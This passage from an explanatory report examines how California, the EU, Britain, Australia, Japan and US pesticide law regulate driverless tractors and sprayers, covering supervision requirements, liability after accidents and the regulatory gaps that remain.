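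But Monarch wanted the same 7 feet to apply whatever the tractor was pulling. A tool 12 metres wide reaches almost 20 feet to each side of the tractor's centre line, so someone well outside the 7-foot limit could still be in the tool's path. The stop buttons have a similar weakness, because a person has to get close to a moving tractor to press one.

The board rejected the petition four to three in June 2022. It wanted the results of Monarch's trial before writing a rule. According to Agri-Pulse, several members also objected that the trial used two farms without unions. David Thomas, who chaired the board and led a construction union, said that workers who can lose their jobs "at the whim of the employer" won't speak up. Monarch's chief of staff told the board that the tractors had logged more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. By the method used earlier for accident-free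 hours, that record is compatible with one injury every 430 hours.

Members representing management thought that driverless tractors would reach California anyway, and that the state would learn more by studying them than by refusing them. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, argued that some kinds of accident appear only after many machines have worked for a long time in varied conditions. The trial's two vineyards couldn't provide that variety. He also criticised the trial for lacking clear criteria for moving to large-scale use. His argument supports testing on more farms, but also caution, since it implies that the first farms to use these machines will discover hazards nobody predicted.

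### Driverless work in empty fields

In August 2024, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, issued a memo that allows driverless tractors as long as no workers are in the "zone of danger". According to the law firm Haynes Boone, employers must judge for themselves whether workers would be in that zone. If so, they can apply for a variance, which is permission to depart from a rule under set conditions.

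The memo's test depends on where workers are rather than how well the tractor detects people, so it suits a fenced grain field at night much better than a lettuce harvest. Little told Rice Farming that many kinds of farm work need people around, which restricts the use of autonomous equipment. The memo also leaves a safety problem, because an employer can move workers out of a field but may not know that a child has walked in.

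When the board agreed to set up an advisory committee that November, Cal/OSHA proposed starting with small machines. They would have to weigh less than 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and go no faster than 2 miles an hour, according to Agri-Pulse. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* quotes the agency as calling this the "best way to collect data" on how anti-collision technology works around people, but says the conditions are probably impossible to meet.

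The energy of a moving machine shows how cautious the limits are:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 500-pound machine (227 kg) moving at 2 miles an hour (0.89 m/s) has about 90 joules of kinetic energy. The kiwifruit vehicle in Bell's hazard analysis, which weighed 1,900 kg and drove at 3 m/s, had 8,550 joules, or 94 times as much. The small machine would also stop in about 65 centimetres. But with a tool 1.5 metres wide it would cover only 1.2 acres an hour, so a grower with 100 acres would need several machines or a long time to finish the work.

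Weight and speed limits reduce the danger of being crushed but don't address the dangers of a spinning blade, a chemical spray or an ultraviolet lamp, any of which a machine under 500 pounds could carry. Data from machines this light would also be weak evidence of how a five-tonne tractor brakes on wet soil.

### Four options and no decision

The committee met three times in 2025, and the staff then presented four options to the board. The table lists the options as Agri-Pulse reported them.

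| Option | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people | Excludes ordinary tractors |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer during tests | Could take years before normal use |
| State approval | Cal/OSHA approval before commercial use, plus prompt reports of accidents and near misses | The agency already has a backlog |
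| No new rule | Variances case by case under the existing rule | Slow, and only Monarch had obtained one |

The second option borrows from California's system for self-driving cars. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) argues that a process based on that system could take close to a decade. AEM represents the companies that would have to comply, so its estimate may be high, but many start-ups don't last even half that long.

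Farm groups mostly objected to the third option. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that dozens of manufacturers could send Cal/OSHA hundreds of applications. He added that manufacturers update their systems every few years, so the agency might finish reviewing a machine just as the next version came out. Little would rather let machines that meet international standards work in fields, as they do elsewhere. But, as the hazard analysis section explained, ISO 18497 leaves many decisions to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so this would require a lot of trust in manufacturers.

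Shutske and other safety specialists proposed combining several measures, including design standards, black-box recording of near misses, geofences, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review for models that will operate near people. The agency would have less work because a tractor that works only in empty fields would skip the final review. The black boxes would also provide the near-miss records that the state lacks.

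The board chose none of the four options. AEM reports that on 20 November 2025 the board declined to vote on the recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution. Agri-Pulse, whose account is less favourable to the industry, reports that the board's chair, Joe Alioto, called the staff report purely informational and said no decision would come soon.

Little seems to have happened since. In spring 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the committee's last meeting as August 2025 and the next step as undetermined. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's agenda for 16 July, in *Public and Business Meeting* (2026), has no item on driverless tractors, and all 25 variances up for approval concerned elevators. The California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) describes lobbying the governor and legislative leaders instead. At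 the end of August, Coryell reported that state code still required human direction.

Monarch's five-year variance was due to end in August 2026, and a published extension or final report is hard to find. Agtonomy, which makes driverless tractor systems, applied for an experimental variance in January 2025, but the outcome is also hard to find. The board had rejected Monarch's petition partly to wait for the trial's results, so the state may have gained very little by waiting.

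### EU machinery law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines that travel, work and carry out their safety functions without constant input from an operator. The maker must either design such a machine to work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or fit it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles.

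The regulation also requires a supervisory function, which lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and give it a few commands: stop, start, or move to a safe position. The function must let the supervisor start or move the machine only when they can see it and its working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. It must also warn of dangerous situations that need attention. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.

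This comes close to the duty that studies of supervisors support, which is to check the pictures before a restart. The regulation defines supervision as remote and not permanent, so a farmer doesn't have to watch constantly and could let a planter run overnight, responding to alerts. But it doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor or the time allowed for answering an alert. A maker could meet the technical requirement even if a tired farmer with eight tractors left each one waiting for half an hour.

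Makers must also assess how a machine's behaviour could change if it keeps learning after sale. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and area, and someone must always be able to correct it. For example, if a weeding robot learns from a farmer's corrections that tall green shapes are usually harmless, the maker must prevent that learning from dangerously changing the limits of the robot's safety functions.

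The regulation requires outside assessment only for certain categories of machinery, including systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions. Some guides overstate this duty, including *Autonomous Agriculture* (2026) by the tyre maker BKT, which tells farmers that autonomous machinery needs certification by an outside body. A tractor with a simple laser scanner wouldn't fall into the machine-learning category. A camera detector that the maker trains before sale and then freezes is a less clear case. The maker could argue that it no longer evolves, although its mistakes are as hard to predict as those of a detector that does.

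For self-evolving systems, the machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software and keep it available for a year. BKT also describes this duty too broadly, writing that machines must log all their decisions for a year. Records of safety-software versions and interventions must remain available for five years. These rules could cover a log of why a tractor failed to stop for a worker, but would not cover a log of why it sowed at the wrong depth. The records exist to prove compliance to the authorities, so an injured worker might need a court order to see them.

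The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. A failed wireless connection must not create a dangerous situation. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its safety software, which would help an investigator tell whether a problem came from the manufacturer's update or from tampering.

Ordinary tractors have their own EU approval law, Regulation 167/2013, and are not fully covered by the machinery law. A self-driving sprayer and a driverless tractor pulling a sprayer may therefore need different paperwork for the same job.

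### Farm machines under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally classed AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, manage their risks and design them so that people can oversee them. BKT's guide gives August 2027 as the date for farm vehicles, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products, 2 August 2028. Until then, the machinery law will matter more for farm robots than the AI Act.

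Laws and safety rules focus much less on decision systems than on machines. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing, but not choosing how much nitrogen to put on a field. If a controller's decisions cause nitrate to leach into a river, that is more likely to break a water-pollution law than the AI Act, and the water-pollution law applies to the farmer.

### British, Australian and Japanese codes

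Britain, Australia and Japan rely more on guidance. In 2023, the British standards body BSI published BS 8646, a code of practice for using autonomous machinery in farming and horticulture. In 2021, Australian grain growers and machinery groups published a code for field machines with autonomous functions. Japan's agriculture ministry issued safety guidelines for robotic farm machines in 2017.

The Japanese guidelines first covered machines that a user watches from in or beside the field, and they make that user responsible for keeping other people out. This is why the tractor test from Japan's national farm research organisation assumes an operator in or near the field. The British and Australian codes are more like planning guides for farms that want to use the machines, with advice on assessing the site and preparing for emergencies.

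All of these codes are voluntary, but British and Australian employers have a general legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable to protect workers and other people. After an accident, an inspector or court can compare the farm's precautions with the code. A farmer who ignored the advice to assess a footpath would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a walker there.

Guidance is easier to revise than law, which matters when machines change every few years. But it gives careless farmers less reason to comply, because breaking a code of practice isn't an offence in itself. Public figures on how many farms follow these codes are hard to find, so it is unclear how well the voluntary approach works.

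### Who applies the pesticide when nobody is there

US pesticide law is written for human applicators. Only a certified applicator, or someone working under one, may use the most hazardous products, known as restricted-use pesticides. Under the federal pesticide act, the certified applicator can be absent while a "competent person" sprays under their instructions and control, as long as the applicator is available when needed and the label has no stricter requirement.

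A driverless sprayer fits this rule badly because software is not a competent person. On one reading, the certified applicator who sets up the job and starts the sprayer is still applying the pesticide, just from further away. That seems sensible when the applicator chose the product, dose and field. It is much less convincing when software makes those choices overnight, because the applicator would be legally responsible for decisions they never saw.

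Federal worker-protection rules require the person handling the pesticide to suspend spraying immediately if anyone outside the spray crew enters a zone around the equipment. The zone extends 100 feet for spraying from aircraft or with fine droplets, and 25 feet for medium or larger droplets released from more than 12 inches above the ground. A driverless sprayer using fine droplets would have to detect people about 30 metres away in every direction, including behind it, where many machines have blind spots. That is nearly three times the 10.5 metres that the tractor in the earlier example needed to stop from 20 km/h.

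The pesticide label also sets a maximum dose, and exceeding it is illegal. The user is responsible for complying, and the law doesn't require the sprayer to reject an order for twice the legal rate. EU machinery law requires pesticide machines to limit drift and apply the chosen rate accurately, which they can do even when that rate is illegal.

Drones are easier to fit into the law because aviation rules always designate a pilot, even when the aircraft flies itself. An American farmer or contractor who sprays with a drone needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as well as pesticide certification. The FAA's standard rules for small drones cover aircraft that weigh less than 55 pounds with their load, and normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Forty litres of water weighs 88 pounds, so the operator of a drone carrying that much needs an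 additional exemption. In 2025 the agency proposed broader rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including farm work.

States add their own requirements. California's AB 1016 directs the state's pesticide department to create updated certification routes for farmers who spray their own land by drone and for commercial operators, according to the California Farm Bureau. The law doesn't settle who counts as the applicator when a driverless sprayer works on the ground. The legal position of these sprayers is therefore less clear than that of drones, even though they may release chemicals closer to the crop and with less drift.

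### Who is liable after an accident

BKT's guide tells European farmers that "the law still looks to the farmer". This is true of the duty to protect workers, which EU employers keep whether or not a machine has a driver. But the farmer does not always pay for an accident, because liability depends on who caused the harm, what the contracts provide and where the accident happened.

Suppose a contractor brings a driverless tractor to a farm and it hits a worker. One company made the tractor's steering kit and another made its detection software. The table shows who would likely be responsible, depending on the cause of the accident.

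| Cause | Who is most likely to be liable | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The mapped zone included a footpath | Whoever drew or approved the map, often the farmer or contractor | The map and the site assessment |
| The contractor ignored a warning to clean the camera | The contractor | Alerts and maintenance records |
| The software missed a person in conditions that the maker had approved | The software supplier, the kit maker or both | Raw video and the software version |
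| The kit was unsuitable for the tractor's brakes | The kit maker or the installer | Installation records and a braking test |
| An update introduced the fault | The company that released it | Update history |

An accident can have more than one cause. If the camera was dirty and the software failed to warn anyone, a court may divide the loss between the contractor and the supplier. Without the video, the injured worker may be unable to prove either fault.

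In the United States, an injured employee can normally claim workers' compensation without proving that the employer was careless. In return, the employee usually can't sue the employer, but can sue the maker of a defective machine. An injured passer-by can sue the farm as well as the maker, and a neighbour whose vines die from spray drift can claim for the crop.

For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects, even if nobody proves they were careless. This includes defects from updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's liability, which matters for firms that fit autonomy kits to old tractors.

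The directive helps an injured worker much more than a farmer with a ruined crop. It excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, and a farming company can't claim under it at all. If a planter sowed 100 acres too shallow without anyone noticing, the farmer would normally have to rely on the sales contract, which may limit compensation to repairing the planter and could leave the farmer with nearly all the cost of the error.

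A valid claim is also worth little if the company can't pay it. VinePair's *Monarch Tractors Promised to Save American Wine With AI* reports that one dealer sued Monarch over "defective" vehicles in September 2025, and that an Idaho dealer had sued for breach of contract by November. Monarch closed in April 2026. A buyer that buys only a company's technology usually doesn't take on its debts or the claims against it.

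Even people inside the company may disagree about what caused a failure. Carlo Mondavi, a Monarch co-founder who left, said he wanted hardware changes to fix reliability problems, while the chief executive preferred software changes. An injured worker's lawyer would have to determine the cause from outside the company, possibly after the engineers had found other jobs. Compulsory insurance would protect the worker better than a right to sue a bankrupt manufacturer, although insurers would have to set premiums with hardly any accident data.

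### Where the requirements leave gaps

The table compares common failures with the rules that deal with them. "EU machinery law" means the regulation that applies from January 2027.

| Failure | Requirement that would limit the harm | Rules that contain it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main detection system misses a person | An independent stop with its own sensor and computer | None by name. EU machinery law and ISO 18497 require protection against collisions | Makers may meet the requirement in other ways |
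| Someone enters the working area | An exclusion zone | California's 2024 memo, Japan's guidelines, US pesticide rules, and EU machinery law as an alternative to detection | California's memo doesn't require the machine to notice an intruder |
| Software orders too much pesticide | A dose limit built into the sprayer | US pesticide labels limit the dose, but only the user has to obey them | The sprayer may accept an illegal order |
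| Software orders too much water or fertiliser | A cap built into the controller | None of the machine rules described here | Pollution laws mostly apply after the harm |
| The data link or satellite position fails | A safe state that works offline | EU machinery law requires that a failed connection cause no danger | A safe stop can still ruin a crop that needs water or ventilation |
| Nobody can tell what caused an accident | A log | EU machinery law, for safety software | Farming decisions, and easy access for injured people |
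| A person jumps out of the way in time | A near-miss report | Monarch's variance, and California's proposed approval system | No general duty to report near misses |
| Seed goes in too shallow or weeds survive | An early inspection of the work | None of the machine rules described here | The whole loss, unless a contract covers it |
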